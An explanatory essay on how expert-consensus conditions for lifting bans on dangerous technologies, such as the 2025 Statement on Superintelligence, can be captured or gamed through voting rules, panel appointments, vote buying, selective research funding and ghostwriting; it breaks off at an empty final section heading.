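# How Expert-Consensus Conditions on Dangerous Technologies Are Captured and Gamed

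## What a consensus condition is and how it can be manipulated

A consensus condition keeps a restriction or permission in force until a defined group of experts agrees on a stated question. Food law, whaling policy and rules on nuclear plants all contain versions. A prominent recent example is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence that would stay in force until two conditions are met. The project must have "strong public buy-in", and there must be a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will carry it out "safely and controllably". A note above the call describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

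*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the first signatories, along with the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. It also reports a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

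Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), based on interviews with 2,000 US adults, puts 64% in a group "not bought in" to superhuman AI. That group combines the 30% of respondents who think no one should ever develop it with the roughly 34% who would accept it once someone had confirmed that it can be controlled and made safe. A scientific consensus could satisfy only the latter. Fortune (2025) reported the same 64% as wanting superintelligence to be "provably safe and controllable", which is a much stricter condition than agreement among scientists.

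The Statement leaves out most of what a lawyer would need. It doesn't define "scientist", so the count might include every published AI researcher or only those who study safety, and it might or might not include employees of the companies that hope to build the technology. "Safely and controllably" could mean no foreseeable chance of catastrophe, or a chance below some unstated threshold. No institution is responsible for announcing that consensus exists. There are even two definitions of the technology, because Hardin's release defines superintelligence as outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the Statement says "essentially all". A system could meet the first definition without meeting the second.

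### The parts of a condition

Any consensus condition has four parts, and a person who wants to bend the outcome can work on each of them.

- The default is what holds while the experts have not agreed. Under the Statement it is a ban, so a deadlock among scientists keeps the ban going.
- The question asked is the proposition on which the experts must agree. The Statement's is a forecast, that development "will be done" safely. That is harder to settle than a question about a finished product, since the answer depends on how the builders behave as well as on what they build.
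- The relevant community is the group of people whose agreement counts.
- The decision rule fixes how much agreement is enough and who declares that the experts have reached it. "Broad" could mean two-thirds of a vote or something close to unanimity, and that choice, together with the default, affects which side can cheat more cheaply.

The public has no settled view on who belongs to the relevant community either. Respondents to the Bryson Gillette poll favoured leaving decisions about whether and how to develop advanced AI to international scientific organisations and national regulators. Technology companies came fourth overall, but first among the respondents who knew least about current AI. One in five adults trusts nobody for guidance on AI safety.

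The effect of the Statement's prohibition depends heavily on how its details are drafted. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the development of superintelligence, offer a draft treaty to show what the prohibition could look like in practice. The treaty limits training compute rather than giving inspectors a definition of superintelligence to apply. It forbids any training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP (a count of arithmetic operations) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. By their own figures, the existing Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, so a new run of that size would break the treaty. They defend the low limit by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training becomes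 dangerous. Power over the agreement lies with an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, though someone could sign the Statement expecting a panel of scientists to decide.

### Two ways to fail, and who gains

False lifting means ending a ban on an unsafe technology. False blocking means keeping a ban after its stated condition has in substance been met.

Developers and their investors gain from false lifting because they earn revenue sooner, while much of the risk falls on other people. A government that believes it is in a race may also welcome an early finding of safety.

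False blocking benefits a more mixed group. Some are committed opponents whose objection was never mainly about safety. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, described the signatories' motives. He said Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control as a threat to national security, while others feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders feared for human dignity. Convincing evidence of control would address Mullen's concern but not the others. Those other objections aren't dishonest, and they belong under the Statement's second condition, public buy-in. They would become a problem if people presented them as scientific doubts about safety.

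Businesses can also gain from false blocking. Dean Ball, Tegmark's opponent in the debate and a former White House adviser on AI policy, expected industries threatened by AI to use a licensing system as a "cudgel" against it. He also pointed out that somebody must do safety research during a ban. If only a sanctioned group may do it, that group has a monopoly and a reason to keep everyone else out. So either side of a consensus condition may include people with commercial backing and people with sincere beliefs.

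### Capture, gaming and honest disagreement

Capture means steering a body's judgement towards an outside interest through money, careers, appointments or control of evidence. The scholarly definition is narrower. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the 2014 volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, apply the word to regulation that is consistently or repeatedly turned away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry. This must happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself", according to their final clause, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* Under this definition, a regulator whose mistake happens to please an industry is not captured.

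Their definition leaves two difficulties. The first is that the public interest is hard to define, as Carpenter concedes in ProMarket, where he suggests looking for it in the statutes that elected politicians have passed. A consensus condition makes this easier in one respect, because its text supplies the standard from which a captured body departs. The second is that an industry is only one of the interests that might steer a panel of experts. A foundation, a ministry or a campaign group can also pay salaries and propose members, and the broader definition covers them.

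People allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. Moss and Carpenter write in their concluding chapter that there is no longer compelling evidence for the older view that powerful firms inevitably buy their regulators. Capture also comes in degrees, so a panel may be sound on most questions but biased on the one that matters to its funder.

Gaming a condition means using its wording or procedure to get an outcome that the evidence would not support. It doesn't require influence over any expert. The two descriptions of the 64% show how wording can matter. If a statute allowed superintelligence once scientists agreed that it was "safe", a panel could settle on an acceptable level of risk and then ask whether a given design met it. If the statute said "provably safe", an opponent could demand a proof. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, doubts that such a proof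 could ever exist. He says in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the realistic aim is to bring the risk down to an acceptable level, as with most other things. If he is right, adding "provably" would make a demanding condition impossible to meet. A developer could game the same clause in the other direction by getting "safe" defined as "has passed the company's tests".

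Experts also disagree honestly, so a rule that treated every dissenter as bought would be useless. The test for manipulation is whether the verdict would change if the money or the wording changed while the evidence stayed the same. Suppose a manufacturer pays a panel of toxicologists and the panel clears its product. If the same people would have cleared it on the same studies with a neutral funder, they had a conflict of interest (a stake that could have biased them), but it did not change the verdict. If they would not have cleared it, the money produced the verdict. The same test applies to a panel that a campaign group pays and that finds the product dangerous.

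Investigators can't rerun a panel under different conditions, so they look for approximations. They can compare the verdicts of funded and unfunded experts on the same evidence, or ask the same experts a question in two wordings. But funded experts may differ from unfunded ones because the funder hired people who already agreed with it, not because the money changed anyone's mind. Experts may also have good reason to answer two wordings differently, because "is it safe?" and "is it safer than what we use now?" are different questions. The difference becomes gaming when someone presents the answer to one as if it settled the other.

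A larger gap in the test is that it holds the evidence constant. A funder that decides which studies get done, or which results get released, has already shaped the evidence before any expert judges it. Where one party controls the data, the question has to be whether the evidence itself would look different if someone else had paid for it.

### When agreement is a reason to believe

Legislators who write a consensus condition treat agreement among experts as a sign of knowledge. It often is, but the philosopher Boaz Miller (2013) points out in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that researchers can also agree because they share a bias or a common foe. He argues that outsiders who cannot check a claim directly may rely on expert agreement only if knowledge explains that agreement better than luck, a common prejudice or a decision to present a united front.

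Miller gives three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation of a consensus. The experts must share standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms. Several different lines of evidence must appear to support the same conclusion. The group that agrees must be socially diverse, so that no single interest or prejudice could easily account for its view. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and none requires unanimity. Miller says there is a consensus that HIV causes AIDS, although a few scientists deny it.

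Suppose a country bans a new refrigerant until chemists agree that it gives off no dangerous gas in a fire. Forty specialists from nine countries decide beforehand what concentration counts as dangerous. Some work for the maker's competitors, others for insurers, fire services or universities. Laboratory burns, computer models and hospital records from two warehouse fires all suggest that the gas stays below the limit, and thirty-eight of the forty say so, which meets the condition.

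In a second case, forty specialists sign the same sentence after reading one set of burn tests, which the refrigerant's maker ran. All of them come from three institutes that depend on the maker for grants, and they never settled whether "dangerous" means lethal or merely irritating. This agreement fails on every count, even if all forty are sincere and the refrigerant is harmless. A newspaper would report forty signatures here and thirty-eight in the first case, so the worse agreement would look stronger.

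Money need not be involved. Miller's example, taken from earlier work by Beatty, is a 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report on the biological effects of atomic radiation. Leading geneticists drafted it as a consensus statement and masked serious disagreements about what range of exposure was safe. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim authority over radiation safety, and they thought the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty. Without the rivalry, the same evidence might have led to a report that disclosed the disagreements.

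Once a law's consensus condition makes an industry's fate depend on whether experts agree, everyone with a stake in the industry has a reason to produce or prevent agreement. Agreement, or the lack of it, is then weaker evidence than it would have been if nothing had depended on it.

### Too vague, or a permanent ban?

Ball's first complaint about the Statement is that a ban on superintelligence is "nebulous". A law would need a definition, and he expects that any workable definition would cover systems that people want. He imagines a model that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and writes better code than any human, and he sees nothing inherently dangerous in it.

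His second complaint concerns the word "until". In an exchange that Zvi reproduces, Ball says that he would have stayed silent if the signatories had said "we shouldn't do this ever". He objects to a ban that lasts until there is proof of safety, because he does not see how the research could proceed. He argued in the debate that somebody has to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to learn whether it is safe. A ban that covered those experiments would prevent the consensus that could end it, even if nobody cheated. Only a carefully drawn exemption for research could remove this difficulty. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI and signed the Statement, was surprised by Ball's reaction because he had thought the clause was a concession to people like Ball.

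A reader commenting under Zvi's post went further, asking whether any technology had ever met both criteria and naming fire, the printing press and television. The reader concluded that the ban would last "more or less forever". These examples prove little, because those technologies did not have to wait under a general ban for experts to agree. New medicines do start out banned, and many are approved. But the Statement doesn't specify who decides or what kind of evidence they need, as drug law does.

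Tegmark replied that the vagueness was deliberate. People rightly called for an end to child labour, he argued, before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". A short statement shows that many people want a restriction, which creates the political will for lawmakers and experts to work out the details. Ball answered that limits on child labour are far easier to implement. Tegmark's reply is a fair defence of a petition, since nobody expects one to contain a voting procedure. But the protections against false lifting and false blocking still have to be written, and interested parties will be involved in writing them.

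Tegmark's sketch of a law differs somewhat from the Statement. A company would have to persuade independent experts with no financial stake that the harms from its system were small enough to accept, much as a drug maker must. Ball observed that this is a licensing regime. The default is still "no", but an appointed panel replaces broad scientific consensus, so much depends on who sits on the panel and what question it is asked. Ball supposed that if a panel were asked whether a future model would take over the world, it would vote nine to nothing that it would not. But a panel of union representatives and other stakeholders might block the same model if asked whether it might eliminate jobs or be dangerous. Tegmark agreed that this could happen. He said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, that a company make a good quantitative case, before launch, that its system will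 not overthrow the US government.

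## How the voting threshold and the default decide who can cheat

Tegmark and Ball argued about who would sit on a licensing panel and what question it would answer. The number of votes the panel needs to reach a decision matters as much.

If a panel of 100 experts needs 90 votes to lift a ban and 80 members honestly favour lifting it, an industry that wants the ban gone has to turn 10 of the other 20. If 95 honestly favour lifting it, those who want to keep the ban have to turn 6 of them, because turning 5 would still leave 90 votes.

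In general, the number of votes each side must change depends on the panel size *n*, the share of votes *q* needed to lift the restriction, and the share of members *s* who honestly favour lifting it. When *s* is below *q*, industry must change *n*(*q* − *s*) votes. When *s* is at least *q*, opponents must change *n*(*s* − *q*) + 1. (If *qn* is not a whole number, it is rounded up first.) Each extra vote required to lift the restriction means industry must change one more vote and opponents one fewer.

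| Votes needed out of 100 | Members industry must turn if 40 honestly favour lifting | Members opponents must turn if 95 honestly favour lifting |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 11 | 45 |
| 67 | 27 | 29 |
| 90 | 50 | 6 |
| 100 | 60 | 0 |

In the last row the opponents have nothing to do, because five honest dissenters are already enough to block.

A drafter can't make both kinds of cheating difficult through the choice of threshold. Under the 90-vote rule, industry would have to turn 90 members if nobody honestly favoured lifting, and opponents would have to turn 11 if everybody did. These two numbers add up to 101 at every threshold, so raising one lowers the other.

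A high threshold for agreement favours whoever wants to keep the default. Suppose a product is legal until 90 of 100 experts agree that it is dangerous. If 95 of them honestly think so, the manufacturer can keep selling it by changing the votes of only 6. A high threshold therefore favours the seller under many product laws, but it favours the supporters of a ban under the *Statement on Superintelligence*, where the default is prohibition.

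### Appointments, absences and payments

So far cheating has meant changing how a member votes, but someone who appoints the members doesn't need to. Suppose a field has 1,000 qualified experts and 400 of them favour lifting a ban. A minister who wants the ban lifted can fill a 100-member panel with 90 of the 400 and, for appearances, ten sceptics. The panel then votes 90% in favour without anyone changing their mind or lying, though most of the field disagrees. An opponent with the same power has an easier job. Even if 950 of the 1,000 experts favour lifting the ban, seating 11 of the 50 dissenters is enough to keep it in place.

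Fixed terms slow this down but don't stop it. If members serve staggered five-year terms, 20 seats come up each year. If a panel starts with 80 supporters, spread evenly across the five groups, and the minister fills every vacancy with a supporter, the panel has 92 supporters after three years.

Blocking a 90% consensus takes fewer added seats than reaching one. If 80 of 100 members are supporters, industry would have to add 100 more supporters to reach 90%. If 95 of 100 are supporters, opponents would have to add only 6 dissenters to block it, since 95 out of 106 is just under 90%.

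The effect of absences depends on whether the threshold is a share of all members or only of those voting. Suppose 95 of 100 members support lifting a restriction and five oppose it. If lifting it requires 90% of all members, six supporters staying away would block it, just as if they had voted against. If it requires 90% of those voting, the opponents would have to keep 51 supporters away.

Outright payment can cost less than these counts suggest. Dal Bó (2007) describes how an outsider who can reward decisive votes differently from the rest can steer a committee at no cost. The outsider promises each member a large sum if their vote is decisive and a token sum otherwise. If all the members expect the others to accept, no single vote is decisive and refusing achieves nothing, so they all vote as the outsider asks and the outsider never owes the large sums. The scheme fails when lifting the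 restriction requires a unanimous vote, because then every yes vote is decisive.

A buyer who wants to be certain of winning has to spend more. In *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff model a committee whose members all oppose the proposal to varying degrees. When the members vote simultaneously, the cheapest set of bribes that guarantees success goes to at least 50% more members than the threshold requires. A 51-vote rule therefore requires at least 77 bribes, but they can be small. An earlier version, *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (2019), explains that members accept because they expect the proposal to pass however they vote.

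The earlier version also finds that requiring a large majority, combined with a diverse membership, makes a committee more expensive to buy, while larger committees and open voting make it cheaper. Doubling the size of a panel might therefore do little to protect it. In these models the buyer wants to change the default, so they cover false lifting. An opponent who wants to keep a ban under a 90-vote rule still has to win over only a handful of people.

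### One review or many

A panel that refuses to lift a ban will usually review it again. Suppose the technology is unsafe, each review has an independent 3% chance of lifting the ban anyway, and lifting is permanent. The ban survives 20 reviews with probability 0.97^20, or about 54%, so the chance that it is wrongly lifted at some point is about 46%. For *r* reviews with an error chance of *p* each, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*r*.

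Industry has to win only one review, while opponents have to win them all, and this advantage partly offsets a high threshold. To have an even chance of keeping the ban through 20 independent reviews, opponents would need about a 97% chance of winning each one. Over 20 years, annual reviews produce the 46% figure, but a review every five years reduces it to about 11%. A rule that lets developers demand a new review whenever they like therefore helps them considerably, even if each panel is careful.

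If lifting is reversible and every review decides afresh whether the ban should be in force, the chance of at least one false lifting in 20 reviews is still 46%, but the next review will probably correct it. The chance that the ban is wrongly off at any moment is only 3%. For this to work, the law must have the panel vote on the same question each time. If restoring the ban also takes 90 votes, lifting has changed the default, and 11 members can now keep the technology legal. The legal power to restore the ban also helps little when the harm is permanent, as it might be with an organism that has spread in the wild.

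Independence is a strong assumption, because successive panels often have the same members and read the same studies. In the extreme case, there is a 3% chance that the whole field shares a blind spot, and either every panel makes the same mistake or none does. The chance of false lifting is then 3% whether there is one review or twenty. Correlation therefore makes permanent lifting less dangerous than it would be under independence, where the chance is 46% after twenty reviews. But it makes reversible lifting more dangerous, because the later panels that should catch the error will repeat it. Correlation also helps committed opponents, because 11 members who always vote no will block lifting at every review.

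### Strategic votes under a unanimity rule

All of this arithmetic assumes that members vote the same way whatever the threshold is. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that the threshold can change how people vote. In their model of a criminal jury, requiring a unanimous verdict can produce high rates of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, although most people assume that it protects innocent defendants while letting more guilty ones go.

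A panel that must be unanimous to lift a ban has the same structure, with "safe" in place of "guilty". Suppose the panel has three members, and each runs a test that is right 80% of the time. Before the tests, the technology is as likely to be safe as dangerous. All three members want to lift the ban if the technology is more likely safe than not.

A member whose test comes out badly would vote no if she went by that test alone. But her vote affects the outcome only if both of the others vote yes, since otherwise the ban stays. In that case, if the others are voting according to their tests, there are two good results against her one bad result, and the technology is probably safe. So she votes yes despite her own result.

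Her colleagues can reason the same way, which weakens the argument. If everyone voted yes regardless of their results, she would learn nothing from the other two yes votes, and she should rely on her own result and vote no. In the stable outcome, members who get a bad result vote yes some of the time.

Her bad result makes the odds four to one against safety. She is indifferent between voting yes and no when the other two members' yes votes bring the odds back to even. For that, each of those votes must be twice as likely if the technology is safe as if it is dangerous, which happens when members with bad results vote yes two times in seven. Each member then votes yes on a dangerous technology with probability 3/7, and all three do so with probability (3/7)^3, or about 8%. If they had voted according to their tests, the probability would have been 0.8%.

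Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that the chance of convicting an innocent defendant can rise with the size of the jury. Likewise, the chance of lifting the ban on a dangerous technology can rise with the size of the panel. When all twelve members must agree, the other eleven yes votes together have to offset only one member's bad result, so each vote carries very little information. Members with bad results vote yes about 81% of the time, and the panel lifts the ban on a dangerous technology 14% of the time and keeps the ban on a safe one 37% of the time. If seven votes out of twelve were enough, members could vote according to their tests, and the panel would wrongly lift the ban about 0.4% of the time and wrongly keep it about 2% of the time.

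These figures depend heavily on how cautious the members are. If all twelve insisted on being 90% sure of safety, false lifting under unanimity would drop to 0.7%, while false blocking would rise to about 65%. The effect also depends on every member being open to persuasion. If even one member will always vote no, the effect disappears and the ban can never be lifted.

People behaved somewhat like this in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), which put groups of three and six in a comparable position. Under the unanimity rule, a large fraction of people voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence. The model explained individual votes well but was less accurate about group decisions.

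### What discussion changes

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors vote without talking to each other. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) added communication among jurors and the possibility of a mistrial, both features of real trials. He found that with either one, jurors can vote honestly under fairly general conditions, and that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

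Coughlan models discussion as a non-binding straw poll, in which members report their results and everyone sees the totals before voting. If they all agree on how much evidence is enough, nobody gains by misreporting, and once they have pooled their results they all vote the same way. Nobody has to guess what the others know from their yes votes. Mistrials also help, because a lone holdout causes a new trial rather than an acquittal. A panel with regular reviews is a little like this, since a no vote leaves the question open until the next review.

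The reply works only if members share a standard of proof, and members of a panel on a disputed technology probably won't. According to Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013), in *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, Coughlan's analysis implies that when members know one another's leanings, even an arbitrarily small chance that they will disagree after seeing all the evidence is enough to stop them from sharing it honestly.

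Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, asked what happens when members don't know each other's preferences. Suppose some members are eager and would lift the ban if even one of three results were good, while others are cautious and want all three to be good. An eager member with a bad result must decide whether to report a good one in the straw poll.

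Under unanimity, the lie carries no risk for the eager member. If it persuades cautious colleagues whose own results were good, the panel lifts the ban, as the eager member wants. If every other result turns out to be bad, the eager member can still vote no and keep the ban in place alone. Under majority rule, the eager member has no veto, so the lie might convince two other eager members, both with bad results, to lift a ban that none of the three would want lifted if they knew the truth. That risk can be enough to keep people honest. With tests that are 80% accurate, the condition for an eager member to tell the truth holds as long as each colleague has less than about a 64% chance of being cautious.

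So a unanimity rule gives members the weakest reason to be candid. In Austen-Smith and Feddersen's model, making members declare their biases before they debate also discourages them from sharing evidence honestly, even though such declarations are a standard protection against conflicts of interest.

Later theory reverses both results when members can produce evidence that others can check, as scientists with data usually can. Deimen and colleagues show that members with different standards can often share information honestly when the evidence is rich enough to vary in coherence, though they exclude unanimity rules. They also cite experiments by Goeree and Yariv in which members of divided committees told the truth far more than the theory predicts. But Odora's *Deliberation and Voting* finds that when voters' interests partly conflict, truthful communication is never stable in a large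 enough electorate, whatever the voting rule. A consensus condition that polls a whole scientific field would be closer to such an electorate than to a jury.

### A few people who never move

A "broad scientific consensus" might have to form through thousands of conversations, without a panel. Physicists have built simple models of how this could happen. In one, the voter model, everyone holds one of two opinions, and at each step a randomly chosen person adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. A finite group that follows this rule always ends in complete agreement. In the standard versions, an opinion's chance of winning equals the share of people who held it at the start.

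*On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) adds zealots, people who influence others but never change their own opinion. If only one side has zealots, everyone else eventually joins them. Even one zealot on each side makes full agreement impossible and keeps the persuadable people switching between the two opinions.

In the simplest case, where everyone can influence everyone else, average support settles at the share of zealots who are in favour, whatever the group believed at first. Six zealots in favour and two against produce 75% support on average. A 90% average requires nine zealots in favour for every one against.

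How far opinion strays from that average depends on the number of zealots and hardly at all on whether the field has a thousand people or a hundred thousand. With one zealot on each side, every split is equally likely, so support for lifting is at 90% or more about a tenth of the time. Mobilia and colleagues' formula lowers that to about 3% with two zealots on each side, 0.3% with four, and 0.003% with eight. They estimate that the average wait before opinion first reaches a given majority grows exponentially with the number of zealots.

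A ban that ends permanently the first time support reaches 90% could therefore end through drift alone if there are very few zealots, but would almost never end with a few more on each side. The zealots' positions also matter. When Mobilia and colleagues placed two opposing zealots next to each other on a grid, their effects largely cancelled out and the rest of the group came close to agreement.

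These results come from one family of models. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, describes variants in which people respond to their neighbours in more complicated ways. In one of them, the population swings between two lopsided majorities when the level of zealotry is low, and opinion gathers around a single value only when zealotry is above a critical level.

### No new evidence

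The voter model's most serious omission is evidence. People in it change their opinions only by copying each other, so an experiment that settled the question would have no effect. Real scientists do change their minds in response to data. Someone who votes no for ten years while waiting for a particular test is not a zealot, although their voting record would look the same as a zealot's.

The threshold formulas have a similar gap, because they treat honest support as fixed. A good study that persuaded 15 members to switch from no to yes would raise the 100-member panel's yes votes from 80 to 95 without any cheating. The jury models include evidence, but they assume it arrives once and has a known accuracy. They also assume each member's share of the evidence is independent of the others', whereas the members of a real panel have mostly read the same papers.

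None of these models lets an interested party choose which studies exist, but models of selective research funding do. In the example of the 100 experts, an industry that is ten votes short may find it easier to pay for research that persuades ten honest members than to bribe or replace them.

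## How industry produces agreement that a product is safe

A company that pays for research can persuade honest experts that its product is safe without falsifying anything. It can choose which researchers to fund, which results to publicize and whose names go on a paper. It can also arrange the meeting where experts settle on a shared position, or withhold data that no one else has.

### Funding researchers who already agree

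In the late 1970s many cardiologists hoped to prevent heart attacks with drugs that suppress arrhythmias, the irregular heartbeats that set off most heart attacks. They disagreed about how to test the drugs, and *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes the two extremes. Bernard Lown of Harvard had proposed the idea but warned that the drugs could threaten patients' survival, and researchers around him judged a drug by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged it by whether the arrhythmias stopped, which took days or weeks to find out. A study of survival took years and cost far more.

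Drug companies funded researchers who counted arrhythmias. Winkle lost his contracts after he noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously. Morganroth kept his funding and published prolifically. Researchers like him wrote textbooks and sat on advisory panels of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and by the mid-1980s even scientists without industry funding were counting arrhythmias. In 1989, a randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. Estimates of how many people the drugs killed start in the tens of thousands.

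Morganroth had recommended the same methods before he worked with industry, and many industry-funded researchers played leading roles in the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner conclude that the companies didn't need to corrupt anyone. They call the mechanism industrial selection because industry funding determined which honest scientists became influential.

They built a computer model to check whether this could happen among researchers whom money never sways. In the model, twenty researchers choose between giving a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time, and giving nothing, which succeeds 50% of the time. But the researchers define success differently, so both rates vary from one researcher to another, and some methods make the drug look better than it is. In every round, each researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever option seems better, shares the results and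 revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement copies the methods of an existing member, with a higher chance of copying someone who runs many trials.

The drug company then funds anyone whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than three percentage points. The money pays for extra trials but doesn't change what the recipients believe. Suppose that five of the twenty researchers qualify, that everyone normally runs 75 trials, and that funding adds 100. The five's share of the field's trials rises from 25% to about 44%, so they train about the same share of newcomers. Those newcomers inherit their methods and qualify for funding too. Once nine researchers use these methods, they train about two-thirds of newcomers.

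In the simulations, even small industry grants made the field significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and larger grants reduced the likelihood further. Public funding could make this worse, because an agency that funded the most productive researchers gave a disproportionate share to those whose output the company had already raised. The field became more reliable when the agency ignored industry-funded trials.

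In this model, researchers often settled on the worse option even without company money when their methods varied widely. If everyone used the same method, company funding had no effect because the company had nobody to select. Researchers in the model also cannot discover that a method is bad, although real cardiologists eventually did.

Comparing funded experts with unfunded ones can fail to reveal industrial selection. A comparison in 1986 might have found both groups counting arrhythmias. The funded researchers could also have said truthfully that money had not changed their minds.

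Companies select research questions as well as people. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a study by Fabbri and colleagues of research projects sponsored by the food industry. Of these projects, 40% focused on lack of physical activity and 10% on highly processed food. Even if every project was sound, a panel that read them all would learn much more about exercise than about the sponsors' products.

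### Sharing only the convenient results

A company can also choose which results to publish after seeing them. The same article reports discrepancies between the protocols of company-sponsored drug trials and what the companies published, and cites research by Vedula and colleagues on internal documents about gabapentin, an epilepsy drug.

In 1954 the tobacco industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet promoting the studies that suited the industry. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this tactic, which it calls selective sharing.

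In one model, scientists know that an old treatment works half the time. A new one works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists think it might work only 45% of the time. Those who favour the new treatment test it on a few patients each round, share their results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policy makers start out sceptical and run no tests, but listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist who wants to protect the old treatment sees every result and shows the policy makers only those in which the new treatment did badly.

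In about 26% of honest studies with ten patients each, the new treatment will work for fewer than five patients. If all twenty scientists test it, each study will have on average one more success than failures, or 20 more in total. But in about five of the studies the treatment will fail more often than it works, and together these will have about 16 more failures than successes.

In an average round, a policy maker who listens to ten of the scientists hears 10 more successes than failures from them, and 16 more failures than successes from the propagandist. In this model, each success multiplies the policy maker's odds that the new treatment is better by 55/45, and each failure divides them by the same amount, so the odds fall by more than two-thirds. Someone who began with 25% confidence in the new treatment would fall to about 1% after three average rounds, even though every study was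 honest and the scientists were converging on the truth.

This policy maker would have to listen to at least 16 of the 20 scientists to move towards the truth, partly because the policy maker counts some bad results twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. If each study were counted only once, listening to nine would be enough. Weatherall and colleagues also found that removing the double-counting weakened the propagandist without changing the general pattern.

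Larger studies give the propagandist far fewer misleading results to use. About 13% of studies with 100 patients each would point the wrong way, compared with fewer than 0.1% of studies with 1,000. Adding scientists may not help, because if policy makers still listen to only ten, a bigger field just gives the propagandist more misleading results to pass on. A long debate can also favour the propagandist, because more of these results accumulate.

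A company that runs its own experiments to defend an old treatment does best to make them very small. If it has enough money for 50 patients and puts them all in one study, there is only about a 20% chance that the study will favour the old treatment. If it runs 50 studies of one patient each, it can expect 22 or 23 to favour the old treatment, and it can publish those and withhold the rest. In the simulations, policy makers still moved towards the truth when a well-meaning journalist reported one result from each side, but they did so more slowly.

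The policy makers in the model never ask why one source reports only unfavourable results. Weatherall and colleagues say that modelling alone can't establish that the tobacco campaign worked this way, so they rely on the historical record for that.

The two models imply different weaknesses in a consensus condition. Selective sharing does not change scientists' own opinions, so a direct poll of the field would avoid the problem, but a minister who declared a consensus after reading a selection of studies could be misled. Industrial selection changes the field itself, so even an accurate poll would reflect industry's influence.

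### Ghostwriting

In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of the weedkiller Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate. The named authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. In 2017 a lawsuit revealed an email in which an employee of Monsanto, the manufacturer, suggested saving money on another paper "by us doing the writing and they would just edit & sign their names". The employee recalled that the company had done the same with the 2000 review, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025).

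The journal retracted the review in late 2025. Most of the concerns listed by Martin van den Berg, the journal's co-editor-in-chief, were about Monsanto employees who had apparently helped write the review without being named as coauthors. He also objected that the authors had relied on unpublished Monsanto studies to conclude that glyphosate did not cause cancer, although other studies existed.

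Van den Berg said nobody had complained to him directly until 2025, when Alexander Kaurov and the historian of science Naomi Oreskes asked for a retraction. They had found that the review was among the 0.1% most cited articles on glyphosate. Researchers and writers of policy documents had kept citing it without criticism after the email came out.

New York Medical College, where Williams worked, said in 2017 that it had found "no evidence" that he broke its rule against signing ghostwritten papers. Bayer, which has since bought Monsanto, says the acknowledgements properly credited the company's scientists.

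*Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, July 2026) calls for the journal to reverse the retraction. It argues that the editor identified no scientific flaw, that Williams, Kroes and Munro had disclosed the limits on their access to proprietary data, and that regulators who saw all the data reached similar conclusions. The signatories include many academics and a former editor of the journal, as well as people from Dow Chemical and the consulting firm Exponent. The corporate affiliations are a reason to check the argument, but they don't refute it.

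The retraction reduces the number of independent opinions that glyphosate is safe, but it does not show that glyphosate is dangerous. Anyone who counted the 2000 review as an outside check on Monsanto's position was probably counting Monsanto twice. Regulators can repair some of the damage by leaving the review out, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has said that its new glyphosate assessment will not rely on it, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports a further inquiry into two other articles, whose authors deny that anyone else wrote them.

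### Arranging the consensus

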